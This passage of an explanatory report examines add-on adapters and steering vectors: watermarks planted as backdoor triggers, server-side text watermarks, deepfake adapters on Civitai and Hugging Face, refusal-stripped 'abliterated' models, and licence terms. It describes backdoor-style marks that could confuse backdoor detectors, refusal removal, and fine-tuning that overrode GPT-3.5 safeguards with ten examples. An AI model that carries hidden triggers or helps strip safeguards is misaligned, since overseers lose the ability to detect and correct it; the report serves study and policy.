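If a copier adds T + P − N to the base model, the model responds to P's secret string. Subtracting it adds N, so the model responds to N's string instead. To help the marks survive merging, the researchers trained them with randomly chosen, unrelated adapters attached.

They tested the method on Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and on Flan-T5-large, a small language model from 2022 that sorted film reviews into positive and negative. With three other adapters attached, Flan-T5 gave the planted answer every time, whether the marked adapter was added or subtracted. Its accuracy on ordinary reviews changed by less than a percentage point. Stable Diffusion produced the planted style in 97 to 100% of cases, but each figure comes from only 36 pictures, so 97% means one picture failed.

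These rates are for marked models. Before accusing anyone, the owner also needs to know how often an unmarked model would give the planted answer by chance, which could be often when there are only two possible answers. One of the planted answers was "negative", so the sensible test is to add its secret string to positive reviews. If a model misjudges 5% of positive reviews and its errors are independent, it would misjudge ten in a row about once in ten trillion tries. The errors may not be independent, because all ten inputs contain the same odd string. The owner should therefore run the same test on several models that certainly don't contain the adapter.

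The owner must also be able to send inputs to the suspect model, which the illustrator can't do if all she has is the advertisement.

### AuthenLoRA: a code in every picture

Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AuthenLoRA*, put the mark into the pictures themselves. They first trained two networks, one that turns a 48-bit code into a faint change to an image and one, the decoder, that recovers the code. Then they trained an adapter for Stable Diffusion 1.5 to learn a style and that faint change together. The change to each weight matrix has the form

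ΔW = B · diag(s) · A

where another small network computes the list s from the code. The personal adapters of Chen, Zhu and colleagues have the same form, with the user's own numbers in the middle. Because only s depends on the code, the illustrator can give each customer a copy with a different code without retraining. A picture then identifies the customer whose copy produced it, though if someone stole that copy, it would point to the wrong person.

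The decoder returns 48 bits for any picture, marked or not, so the owner has to decide how many must match. If the bits from an unmarked picture were random, the chance of at least k matches would be

P(k) = [C(48, k) + C(48, k+1) + … + C(48, 48)] / 2⁴⁸

where C(48, i) is the number of ways to choose i bits out of 48. For k = 41 this is about one in 3.2 million, which is inside the one-in-a-million limit that Shi and colleagues set. Their decoder got 98.85% of the bits right, an average of about half a bit wrong per picture, and every marked picture passed. After routine processing such as compression and blurring, 96% passed.

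That limit works for checking one suspected customer. If the illustrator compared an unmarked picture with a million customers' codes, the picture would have about a 27% chance of matching at least one. Raising the limit to 45 matches would cut that chance to less than one in ten thousand, and nearly all marked pictures would still pass if the decoder's errors are random.

The bits from unmarked pictures may not be random, though. In a separate test, Shi and colleagues counted a picture as unmarked only if the decoder returned all zeros or all ones. Their decoder, trained to return zeros for unmarked pictures, wrongly found a mark in 1.15% of them. Without that training the rate was 100%, as it was for several older methods. This test disadvantages the older methods, because a decoder that returns random bits will almost never return 48 identical ones. Still, 1.15% is the more relevant figure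 for a site that wants to know whether a picture has any mark.

The mark had little effect on image quality. The marked pictures scored 68.3 on FID, a measure of how much two sets of images differ statistically, and the unmarked originals scored 69.0 (lower is better).

File size was a bigger problem. The main version has rank 320 and takes up 413 MB. At rank 64 and 83 MB, the decoder still detected the watermark in every picture. At rank 32 and 41 MB, it got only 58% of the bits right, not far above guessing, and detected the watermark in none. The code is only six bytes, but the adapter needs enough capacity to both draw the style and alter every picture consistently. An 8 KB steering vector would probably have far too little, although nobody tested one here.

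### LoRA-Key: one mark for many adapters

With AuthenLoRA, a creator has to train the watermark into every new adapter. In *LoRA-Key* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), each creator instead trains a single watermark adapter that contains their code and adds it to any style adapter before publishing.

Adding two independently trained adapters can spoil the pictures. To reduce the damage, the researchers compute one list of adjustments, g, that makes the mark easier to detect and another, c, that preserves the picture's content. At each training step, they compute both and remove the part of g that lies along c, using the same kind of projection that can remove the refusal component from a steering vector.

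Wang and colleagues compared the result with AuthenLoRA on adapters for particular subjects, such as one dog, and for artistic styles. They set the threshold to give a calculated false-positive rate of one in a million.

| | No mark | AuthenLoRA | LoRA-Key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects: bits correct | – | 94.3% | 98.2% |
| Subjects: pictures detected | – | 91% | 100% |
| Subjects: FID (lower is better) | 17.5 | 19.9 | 18.7 |
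| Styles: bits correct | – | 94.9% | almost 100% |
| Styles: pictures detected | – | 93% | 100% |
| Styles: FID | 18.1 | 28.9 | 20.6 |

AuthenLoRA did worse here than in its inventors' tests, where the decoder detected the watermark in every picture. The base model, subjects and prompts were different, so neither result is necessarily wrong. LoRA-Key's near-perfect scores also come from its inventors. On six adapters that other people made and published, LoRA-Key got an average of 96.1% of the bits right. The one-in-a-million false-positive rate again assumes that unmarked pictures give random bits.

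Marking ten adapters took 5.1 hours with LoRA-Key, including 4.8 hours to train the watermark adapter, and 154 hours with AuthenLoRA. But LoRA-Key's mark is less specific. If a creator publishes fifty adapters with the same code, the mark in a picture identifies the creator but not the adapter or customer. The creator also has to keep the watermark adapter secret, because anyone who obtained it could attach it to a harmful adapter and make that adapter's pictures trace back to the creator.

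In all three studies, the marks usually survived merging with several other adapters, with some loss of accuracy. Lv and colleagues and Wang and colleagues also found the marks held up fairly well after further training of the adapter or the base model. These tests don't show that a mark would survive a determined effort to remove it.

### Could a provider or site require marks?

Adapter watermarking schemes mostly protect creators against copying. They assume that an honest owner wants the mark and a copier doesn't. A maker who is causing harm with an adapter has no reason to mark it, so someone else would have to require the mark.

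A sharing site could watermark adapters without relying on their creators. It could train a watermark adapter for each uploader and add it to each of that uploader's files before publishing. According to Wang and colleagues' figures, adding the mark takes less than two minutes per file, but the site would first need about 48,000 hours of training to cover 10,000 uploaders. The site would keep the decoder and could use it to trace a harmful picture to the uploader. Only copies from that site would carry the mark, because the uploader would still have the unmarked original and could share it elsewhere.

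A provider that hosts adapters has less need for watermarks, because it can use its logs to identify which adapter was used for each request. A watermark would help mainly when the provider can't match an output to its logs.

For language models, requiring LoRAGuard's marks could interfere with safety checks. Lv and colleagues train the marks as backdoors that react to a rare string, and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' detector looks for this kind of backdoor. If a provider required the marks, its detector might flag every adapter for a harmless backdoor. If the provider retrained the detector to accept the marks, it might miss harmful backdoors that resemble them. None of these studies tested the marks and the detector together.

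A watermark is no evidence that an adapter is safe, since a backdoored adapter can have a perfect one and many harmless adapters are unmarked. Watermarks help with safety after something has gone wrong, when a site can use them to trace harmful pictures to one uploader and remove that person's files.

### Signed files and published hashes

To establish who published an adapter file, a digital signature is simpler and more reliable than a watermark. The maker computes the file's fingerprint, or hash, and signs it with a private key:

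signature = Sign(private key, hash of the file)

Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed this exact file. With a standard 256-bit hash, false matches are so unlikely that a provider can ignore them. Signing works equally well for an 8 MB adapter and an 8 KB steering vector, and it doesn't affect the add-on's behaviour.

Signatures also save a provider from listing the fingerprint of every permitted file. If its training service signs each adapter, a server can recognise all of them with only the public key. The provider can also allow outside makers by accepting their keys. If a maker is found to be malicious, the provider can block all of that maker's files by no longer accepting its key.

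A signature doesn't prove that the signer made the adapter, because someone can sign a copy of another person's file. Publishing a hash of the file can help, because it shows that the owner had the file by a certain date without revealing it. An illustrator who published her hash in March has good evidence against someone who first published the same adapter in June.

Neither a signature nor a hash survives merging, because the merged file has different bytes, and neither leaves a trace in pictures made with the adapter. People can also discard a signature and run the adapter without it. Companies also sign AI-generated files, and those signatures can be removed too. Claude attaches a signed note to the image files it creates, but according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, re-saving the file or taking a screenshot can remove it.

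A signature proves where a file came from, but not what it does. A provider that has tested an adapter for harmful behaviour can sign a second statement that lists the file's hash, the base model, the test and the result. Another server can then confirm that the provider tested this exact file, though the test may have missed some harmful behaviour.

### Marking the text as the server picks words

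A provider that only wants its models' text to be recognisable can add a watermark as its server selects each word, without changing the adapters. Several companies introduced such watermarks in 2026, after the EU began requiring providers to mark AI-generated content.

An add-on changes the model's probabilities for the next word before the server picks one. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that the company's watermark changes only the source of the randomness in that pick. The server uses a secret key and the previous few words instead of an ordinary random number. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, and traces the general idea to a 2022 proposal by Scott Aaronson.

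Aaronson's method is simpler and illustrates why the mark can remain under any add-on. For each candidate word, the server uses the key and the preceding words to compute a number r between 0 and 1 that looks random. If the model gives the word a probability of p, the server picks the word with the highest value of

r^(1/p)

Averaged over many keys, each word appears exactly as often as the model's probabilities require. Suppose a user's add-on makes the model prefer "overcast" after "The weather today was cold and".

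| Word | r | p without the add-on | r^(1/p) | p with the add-on | r^(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| overcast | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.9 | 0.46 |
| grey | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.77 | 0.1 | 0.35 |

The server picks "grey" without the add-on and "overcast" with it. In both cases it uses the same rule, which favours words with a high r. To check a passage, the provider recomputes r for each word and takes the average. In unmarked text the average should be about 0.5. In marked text, a word that had a probability of p has an average r of

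1 / (1 + p)

so words chosen at p = 0.5 average 0.67. The check requires the key and the text but not the add-on, so the provider can recognise text that its server produced with a user's vector that it has since deleted.

An add-on could weaken the mark by making the model more certain of its words. When the model is certain of a word, p in the formula is 1 and the average is 0.5, the same as in unmarked text. Anthropic says that its mark is sparser in factual passages and code, where there are fewer acceptable choices. A steering vector that forces answers into a rigid format would probably have a similar effect. This is inferred from how the method works, so a provider would still need to measure detection accuracy with its users' add-ons.

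OpenAI's results suggest that the watermark signal is modest even in ordinary prose. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's detector, with a target of 1% false positives, found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token ones. It did much worse on mathematics. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations.

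Neither company's mark identifies the user or the add-on. A provider could try giving each user a separate key, but at a 1% false-positive rate, checking one passage against a million keys would produce about 10,000 false matches. A much stricter threshold would need longer passages. Separate keys would also make every user's text traceable to them, which Anthropic tells its users its mark can't do.

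Anthropic applies its mark worldwide on supported models, including through its API and cloud partners, though on some older models the mark may be unreliable if a customer changes the sampling settings. OpenAI is adding its mark to eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU, but Rijo reports that API customers have to switch it on and that only some models support it. OpenAI's customers use their fine-tuned models through the API, so the mark is at best optional for those models.

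### Who picks the words?

This kind of text watermark depends on whose machine finally selects each word, and that is not always the machine that runs the base model.

| Arrangement | Can the provider mark the text? |
|---|---|
| Provider trains and keeps the add-on | Yes |
| Provider trains it, user may download it | Yes while the provider hosts it, no elsewhere |
| User sends it with each request | Yes |
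| User runs it at home and calls the provider for the base layers | No, if the user's machine picks the words |
| CoSteer | No, because the user's device picks the words |
| User runs everything on open weights | No |

With CoSteer, the provider could ask the device to use a watermarking rule, but it would have to share a key with the user and couldn't rely on the device to follow the rule.

People who run open-weight models can add a watermark to the text. Google has released code for watermarking text with Hugging Face software, according to InfoQ (2026). But users can also leave the watermark out, because it comes from the software that picks words, not from the model.

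Some researchers have tried to build text watermarks into open weights, so that the model produces marked text whatever software runs it. This loses the main advantage of watermarking on a server, which is that an add-on can't change the server's rule for picking words. A LoRA adapter does change the effect of the weights that would contain the mark. Fine-tuning can erase some of these watermarks, though newer ones have survived it in tests.

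## What happened on the sites where adapters are shared?

A base model's maker can't see an adapter that someone runs on their own computer. But if that person publishes the adapter on a sharing site, the site hosts the file and decides who can find it. Civitai and Hugging Face, two of the largest such sites, have had to make this decision thousands of times, mostly about adapters that make an image model depict a real woman.

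### How Civitai and Hugging Face work

Civitai opened in 2022 and specialises in image and video models. Users upload adapters with a title, tags and sample pictures for others to download. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) reports that by November 2024 the site had about 3 million registered users and at least 12 million visitors a month.

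Civitai also runs models, so users without suitable hardware can generate pictures on the site. They pay in Buzz, a site currency that costs a dollar per 1,000. Users can train adapters there too. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites Civitai's own figure of 446,000 LoRA adapters trained in 2024.

Hugging Face is a general library for AI, with over 2.9 million models in July 2026. It also hosts 1.5 million "Spaces", small apps that let visitors try a model in the browser. The author of a Space writes its code, and Hugging Face can supply the computing power to run it.

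When a site runs an adapter, it can check prompts and pictures, as any provider of a hosted model can, but it doesn't see what people make with an adapter they have downloaded.

### 34,439 "Celebrity" models

The best count of adapters for deepfakes (realistic synthetic pictures of identifiable people) comes from the Oxford Internet Institute. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found 34,439 models on Civitai that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", four fifths of them LoRA adapters. People had downloaded the models 14.9 million times, an average of about 430 times each. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released the open-weight image model Flux, and reached almost 2,400 in December.

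Uploaders choose the tags, so this count could include some harmless models and miss harmful ones that lack the tag. The researchers also went through 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux on the two sites and hand-labelled those meant to depict a real person. They left out rarely downloaded files, and on Civitai they looked only at LoRA adapters.

| Variants that depict a real person | Civitai | Hugging Face |
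|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 799 of 7,119 (11%) | 11 of 3,872 (0.3%) |
| Flux | 1,085 of 3,072 (35%) | 186 of 1,286 (14%) |

About 96% of these depicted women. Many uploaders said they needed as few as 20 pictures of the person, and one tutorial promised an adapter in 15 minutes on a consumer computer. People with little public presence are therefore at risk too. One person whom an uploader had tagged as a celebrity had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

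These figures don't show how many sexual pictures people made. For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues generated none, and judged each model's purpose from its name, tags and description. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models "sexy" but only 0.2% "nude". The low figure for "nude" is weak evidence of innocent use, because Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders who wanted to keep their files online a reason to avoid the word. The rule applied to pictures on the site, not to what an adapter could produce after download, so an adapter with modest sample pictures could stay.

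A small group did much of the uploading. Of the 2,804 users who had posted a "Celebrity" model, half had posted only one, but a single user had posted 975. Suspending that account would have removed almost 3% of the total.

Civitai enforced its rules on children more strictly. The Oxford researchers found no models designed for photorealistic depictions of minors. Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material and removing five to ten models a month. The site could evidently screen uploads when it prioritised a rule.

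### Paying for an adapter

Civitai users could also pay for an adapter that didn't exist yet. They posted a "bounty" with a description, example pictures and a reward in Buzz, and other users competed to fulfil it. Ghosh and colleagues collected 4,847 public bounties posted between October 2023 and January 2025, and 62% of them asked for a LoRA adapter.

Nearly half of the bounties (48%) were for adult content, and by September 2024 these requests made up more than half of each week's total. They paid $6.00 on average, compared with $5.30 for other requests. Both figures are minimums because some people arranged extra payments outside the system. At these prices, few makers can have been earning a living from bounties. An adapter is a better purchase than a single picture because the requester can use it indefinitely and pass it on.

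The researchers identified 323 bounties for depictions of real people, 289 of them for depictions of women. Only 24 were openly sexual, but that is probably an undercount. GPT-4.1 did the first sorting, and because it refuses to process very explicit images, the researchers gave it only the title and description of adult bounties. It would therefore have missed any adult bounty that identified the person only in the pictures. It is also hard to tell from an apparently innocent request what the requester will do with the adapter.

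In August 2024, Civitai prohibited bounties for depictions of real people, but they kept appearing. The site also had a notice for these bounties, stating that only work-safe images were allowed and explaining how the person depicted could request removal. The notice appeared on 86% of the non-sexual bounties for real people but only 14 of the 24 sexual ones (58%).

### The AI Forensics investigation of Hugging Face

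In July 2026, AI Forensics, a European non-profit, published *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), an investigation of Hugging Face's Spaces. It reports three separate measurements, which news stories sometimes conflated.

To look for safeguards, the researchers collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces in each of 14 categories. They then used a language model to analyze the source code of the nearly 500 that produce images or video. Only 3% showed any check on the output, and none checked the prompt or the uploaded picture. This method would miss a safeguard outside the Space's code, such as training that makes the model refuse.

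They tested for that with a different, much smaller sample. They identified the models behind the Spaces that Hugging Face ranked as most relevant for image editing and gave each an AI-generated picture of a woman. Seven of the top nine undressed her after one plain six-word request, with no attempt to trick them. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests, according to Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*.

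For the third measurement, the researchers set up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded requests and returned only an error message. In a week the Spaces received 1,081 different requests, and an AI classifier labelled 73% of them sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% sought to undress or sexualise someone in the uploaded picture, and 95% of those people were women. About 53 requests (6.7% of the sexual ones) targeted a minor. Only 3.6% of all requests involved a recognisable public figure, so the Oxford study's focus on celebrities may miss most of the people at risk. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the other people pictured were real.

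Bouchaud and Semenzin call 73% a lower bound because they hadn't advertised the Spaces for sexual use. It may not be one, because someone who gets an error message may reword the request and try again, and removing exact duplicates wouldn't catch those repeats. The investigation also covered apps, regardless of which models or adapters they used, so it shows demand for this kind of picture but not how much of that demand adapters meet.

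Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some app developers use and said it was working on the problem. It also said it could not technically filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. These replies are second-hand, from a letter in which Senator Margaret Wood Hassan cites WIRED's reporting (US Congress Joint Economic Committee, 2026). Hassan asked the company to explain the technical limits and say how many Spaces it had removed.

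The technical objection has some merit, since authors write the code for their Spaces differently and one filter might not fit them all. But Hugging Face could test the apps without scanning every picture they make. A week after Hassan's letter, an update to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) project page described a prototype that runs tests like this automatically, and said it had found Spaces capable of producing such images.

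### What made the sites act

After an investigation by the news site 404 Media, Civitai added a filter to its image generator, and OctoML, which supplied Civitai's computing power, stopped working with the company. The filter blocked sexual prompts about some celebrities but not others, according to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*.

Payment companies had a much larger effect. Under pressure from them, Civitai banned several kinds of extreme content, stopped creators from earning money on depictions of real people and made those depictions harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. This did not satisfy its card processor, and from 23 May 2025 users could no longer buy Buzz or start a membership by credit card, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn,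 Cut Off*.

On 22 May, the day before the cut-off, Civitai announced that it would remove every model and image of a real person, including non-sexual ones. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) called this "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said it had to be finished that week. Civitai also cited new AI laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, but the deadline came from the payment partners. The threat to the site's income led within days to a removal that its own August 2024 rule on bounties had not brought about.

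Payment companies are odd regulators, however. They acted because they didn't want to be associated with this kind of material, and they have no particular duty to the women depicted or to creators with lawful uses.

Hugging Face came under pressure from journalists and officials. In July 2025, the AI news site Transformer asked the company about adapters for sexual pictures of celebrities. The company's head of communications invited people to report such content but did not say whether the company was looking for any itself, according to *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. A year later, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported tools aimed at female politicians and commentators. After the AI Forensics investigation, France's high commissioner for children referred Hugging Face to the European Commission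 and two French authorities, according to Loupia (2026), *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*.

### Where the removed adapters went

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people after the ban, according to *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, University of Zurich, 2025). The paper uses data on 231,252 Civitai models and 40 million images.

Civitai had let uploaders access their files for a short time before deleting them, and users organised to save the files. By the summer, they had put more than 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The new pages had generic names that didn't reveal what the models were for. 404 Media found them using a list from Wagner and Cetinic that included each deleted model's fingerprint.

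Hugging Face could have used such a list to find unaltered copies, and two sites could find them routinely if they shared fingerprints of removed files. But the sites would need to agree on what to remove. 404 Media found nothing in Hugging Face's policy that explicitly banned models of real people, while Hawkins and colleagues quoted a rule against content published without the consent of the people it represents. Under Hawkins and colleagues' interpretation, nearly all of these models already broke the rules.

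Hugging Face was also slow to remove models that clearly did break them. Kamachee and colleagues report that some stayed up for nearly five months despite several requests, and that others remained after the company removed part of the collection.

The 5,000 are only about a tenth of the models that Civitai deleted. Some of the rest moved to other sites. Many creators went to Tensor.Art, a similar site, which soon restricted depictions of celebrities because it too faced pressure over payments. Nobody knows how many people kept private copies, but there were 14.9 million downloads before the ban, so many people could have.

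Closing a public outlet can also push people toward running models at home. In May 2026, the message board 4chan closed a section where users requested sexual pictures, and US platforms began to face penalties for ignoring removal requests. Open Measures' *4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn* found that discussion of image models and LoRA adapters then grew on the board's technology section, with more than 36,000 posts by early September. A post about a tool is much less harmful than a sexual deepfake, and these posts covered all uses of image models. The analysts attribute only part of the increase to people interested in sexual deepfakes.

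### Does removal help if copies survive?

Kamachee and colleagues argue that making the tools harder to find helps, because many offenders are teenagers who will give up if finding them is difficult. They compare this with online piracy. In one study, removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14%, although determined users could still find it.

The comparison is imperfect because someone who can't find a pirated film can buy it, while a sexual deepfake of a classmate has no lawful substitute. But the AI Forensics decoys suggest that convenience matters here too. These little-known browser apps received nearly 800 sexual requests in a week, and at least some of the people who sent them probably couldn't or wouldn't have set up an image model at home. Removing apps like these may reduce use more than removing files that skilled users have already copied.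 None of these studies counted abusive pictures before and after a removal, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### Lawful uses and excessive removal

Civitai's ban covered every depiction of a real person, so it also removed material that few people would object to. 404 Media points out that two of the deleted models depicted Vladimir Putin and could have been used for satire. The ban makes no exception for actors who want to license adapters of their own faces, or for people who want pictures of themselves.

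A rule based on consent would be fairer but harder to apply. Ghosh and colleagues found four bounties in which requesters said the person was themselves or their spouse. One requester said this only after other users had questioned the ethics of the request. The site could not check these claims and gave spouses no way to object. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that sites could require uploaders to show evidence of consent. This would preserve most lawful uses, but it would rule out satire of politicians who did not consent unless the site made an exception.

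Bouchaud and Semenzin say they don't object to AI-generated pornography itself, only to sexual pictures of real people who haven't agreed to them. Creators complained that Civitai removed models without notice or explanation, and automated searches would make mistaken removals more common. When Kamachee and colleagues searched both sites for words often associated with abusive models, they got over 26,000 results, but they warn that having such a word in its name doesn't clearly show what a model is for. Deleting all the results would remove many harmless models.

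### What the base model's maker can do

The companies that make the base models have mostly stayed out of these disputes. Kamachee and colleagues read the technical reports for ten popular open-weight video models. None mentioned testing how the model behaves after harmful fine-tuning, and only half of the models' licences mentioned non-consensual sexual imagery. The researchers wrote to all ten developers and received one brief reply.

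The main exception is Stability AI, which removed adult pictures from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0. Kamachee and colleagues found 37,075 adult variants of the 1.x models on Civitai and only 186 of the 2.x models, about 200 times fewer. They present this as evidence that filtering works.

However, version 2 was unpopular for other uses too. The paper gives the ratio of adult to other variants as 0.49 for 1.x and 0.20 for 2.x, which implies about 75,700 non-adult variants of the older models and 930 of the newer ones. The adult share fell from about 33% to 17%. Filtering may well be part of the reason for the wider unpopularity, since users complained that version 2 was poor at celebrities and artists' styles as well as nudity. A company that filters its data can lose users to one that doesn't, which helps explain why other companies hesitate to filter. People could also keep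 using the 1.x models.

In July 2025, Stability AI prohibited sexually explicit uses of its models. Civitai then withdrew Stability AI's core models from its image generator, according to Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025). Civitai had to comply with the new terms as a business, but Stability AI could do little to enforce them against a person using a downloaded copy in private.

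| Action | Who can take it | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove an adapter | Sharing site | New downloads from that site | Private copies and copies on other sites |
| Hide it from search | Sharing site | Most chance discoveries | Downloads by people who have the link |
| Refuse payment for it | Sharing site or payment company | Tips and paid requests on the site | Free sharing and private deals |
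| Suspend the uploader | Sharing site | Uploads from that account | New accounts |
| Stop running it | Site with its own generator or apps | Use by people who depend on the site's hardware | Use on people's own computers |
| Filter the training data | Base model's maker, before release | Easy production of adult images with the new model | Older models, rival models and retraining |
| Change the terms of use | Base model's maker | Use by businesses that comply | Private use |

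A site can act against a single adapter or uploader after seeing the harm. The most effective measure available to the model's maker comes before release, before anyone has made an adapter, and it affects every user of the model.

A company that runs the model has more control than either, but it has to use that control. Kamachee and colleagues note that xAI's Grok, a hosted model, produced up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour at the height of its misuse, which began in late December 2025.

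### How far this applies to language models

Most of this record concerns image adapters, and some of it doesn't apply to language models. An adapter for a person's face adds something the base model usually lacks, and its title often includes the person's name. A language-model adapter is more likely to remove refusals and expose information already in the model. Its name may indicate this, but the site's operators can't tell from the name what users will ask.

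In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored" or "abliterated", which mean that someone has removed the safeguards, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. That figure doesn't count adapters, but the site faces the same decision about whether to host them. Its policy prohibits models designed for breaking into systems or writing malicious code, but a model that never refuses may not fit that description.

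In October, Hugging Face removed one model whose creator had advertised it for offensive hacking. Other "unrestricted" models by the same creator stayed up, as did models that other people had advertised for the same purpose. The company did not explain to Stokel-Walker why it treated them differently.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular tool for removing refusals, considers refusals censorship and says that removing them only "turns a model into an answering machine". Security testers also have lawful reasons to want a model that will discuss attacks. Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but distinguishes this from offering everyone models with the safeguards already removed.

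Sharing sites will probably find language models harder to police than image models. A woman who finds an adapter that generates images of her can report it and explain the harm, but someone hacked by a criminal with help from an unrestricted language model will rarely know which model was used or where the criminal got it.

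## What may a provider forbid, and who is legally responsible?

A sharing site can delete an adapter because the file is on its servers. A base model's maker can often rely only on a contract, which can forbid almost anything, including add-ons the maker will never see. Such a rule does little unless the user agreed to it and the maker can find out when someone breaks it. Some newer laws apply to people who make, supply or use a harmful tool, whether or not they agreed to any terms, and in a few cases the tool can be a single adapter file.

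### The rules for Inkling

Thinking Machines, which runs the Tinker training service, released its own open-weight model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026. Inkling has 975 billion parameters, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists fine-tuning by other developers among the model's purposes. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), dated the same day, contains the rules for using it.

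The policy covers the weights and "any modified version". Inkling with a LoRA adapter attached is probably a modified version. A steering vector leaves the weights unchanged, so using one arguably doesn't modify the model, but the policy covers use of the original weights too.

Most of the rules concern what people do with the model. They may not use it for weapons with mass-casualty potential, sexual content involving minors, fraud or spam. Some rules affect ordinary businesses, such as the ban on letting the model make automated decisions about someone's job, housing or insurance. A company that offers the model to customers is also responsible for its customers' compliance.

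Under the policy's rule on safeguards, users may not "circumvent, disable, or remove measures implemented in the Model Materials". The sentence ends with a reference to prohibited conduct and content, and it isn't clear whether this reference limits the whole rule. If it doesn't, every adapter that removes refusals breaks the policy. But if it does, a novelist working on a violent thriller could remove refusals, since the policy doesn't prohibit violent fiction. A comma before the reference slightly favours reading it as a limit on the whole rule.

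Under either reading, the rule seems to require intent. Li and colleagues found that vectors for ordinary traits can accidentally weaken refusals. Someone who made a vector for a friendlier tone and weakened refusals this way probably wouldn't have broken the rule.

### Does the policy bind people who download the weights?

Inkling's model card lists its licence as Apache 2.0, a widely used open-source licence. Apache 2.0 lets anyone use, change and redistribute the material for any purpose if they keep certain notices, and its copyright permission cannot be revoked. The licence contains none of the policy's restrictions on use.

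A user pointed out the mismatch on the Hugging Face discussion page for Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling*. The user wanted the company to either state the extra terms clearly, for example in the NOTICE file that Apache 2.0 allows, or stop calling the licence Apache 2.0. A NOTICE file probably wouldn't solve the problem, because under Apache 2.0 it is only informational and can't change the licence.

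The page for an independent copy of the model, Hugging Face's *Inkling* mirror, offers the weights under Apache 2.0 alone and doesn't make the policy a condition of use. The mirror's operator adds that this doesn't affect any separate agreement between a downloader and Thinking Machines. NVIDIA also offers the weights, but its *Inkling* page places the download under the company's own Open Model Agreement and lists Apache 2.0 only as additional information. People could therefore hold the same model under three different sets of terms, depending on where they downloaded it.

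Thinking Machines can argue that users agreed to its policy, under which anyone who downloads or uses the weights accepts the rules. *Inkling-NVFP4*, Thinking Machines Lab's page for a compressed version, shows the Apache label near a link to the policy, so people who download it there have a chance to see both. US courts generally look for evidence that a user had reasonable notice of the terms and did something to accept them.

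The company's case is probably strongest against Tinker customers, who have a contract with it, and weakest against someone who used the independent copy. The company would have trouble relying on copyright instead, because Apache 2.0 permits the copying and because it is unsettled whether copyright protects a model's weights at all.

### Who would enforce the rules, and how would they know?

The policy gives Thinking Machines no right to inspect a user's files and sets out no penalties, though it does give an email address for reporting incidents. The company could still sue for breach of contract, but if someone runs a private adapter at home, the company would first have to hear about it from somebody else.

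Some licence terms apply only when a user shares a modified model. Black Forest Labs' licence for the image model FLUX.1 dev requires anyone who distributes a derivative to state that they changed the model, and forbids them from giving recipients terms that conflict with the company's own. These clauses are easier to enforce because public distribution usually leaves a web page that the company can find.

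A hosted service can enforce its terms directly. According to Hall's *Tinker Terms Readiness Checklist*, Tinker's customers own the changes they make to a base model, but the company can access or remove content to protect the service. Under terms like these, a user can own an adapter and still lose the hosted copy. Hall summarised the terms the day after Tinker's launch, so they may have changed.

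| Rules | What triggers them | How the company could enforce them | How it could learn of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tinker's service terms | Training or running an add-on on Tinker | Remove the add-on from its servers | Inspect files and activity on its own machines |
| Inkling's use policy | Any use of Inkling | Sue, if the user accepted the policy | Reports from other people, or a published add-on |
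| FLUX.1 dev's clauses on derivatives | Distributing a derivative | Sue, or ask a site to remove the file | Search public pages |

Companies have also used their terms as evidence that a model is safe. OpenAI argued that models such as GPT-3.5 weren't high risk if their providers excluded high-risk uses in their guidelines, assessed the potential for misuse and took reasonable precautions, according to Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024). In response, the brief cites Qi and colleagues, who overrode many of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards by fine-tuning it on OpenAI's own service with only ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. Fine-tuning on examples that content filters didn't flag also worked.

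A Stanford HAI brief sensibly concluded that policymakers should focus on how people use modified models rather than on whether the base model is open or closed. But it gives too little weight to the control a provider has over models it hosts. OpenAI could find and delete a harmful fine-tuned model on its own servers, whereas Meta couldn't do the same for a copy of Llama 2 on someone's computer. OpenAI also now tests fine-tuned models before customers can use them, and it is closing its fine-tuning service.

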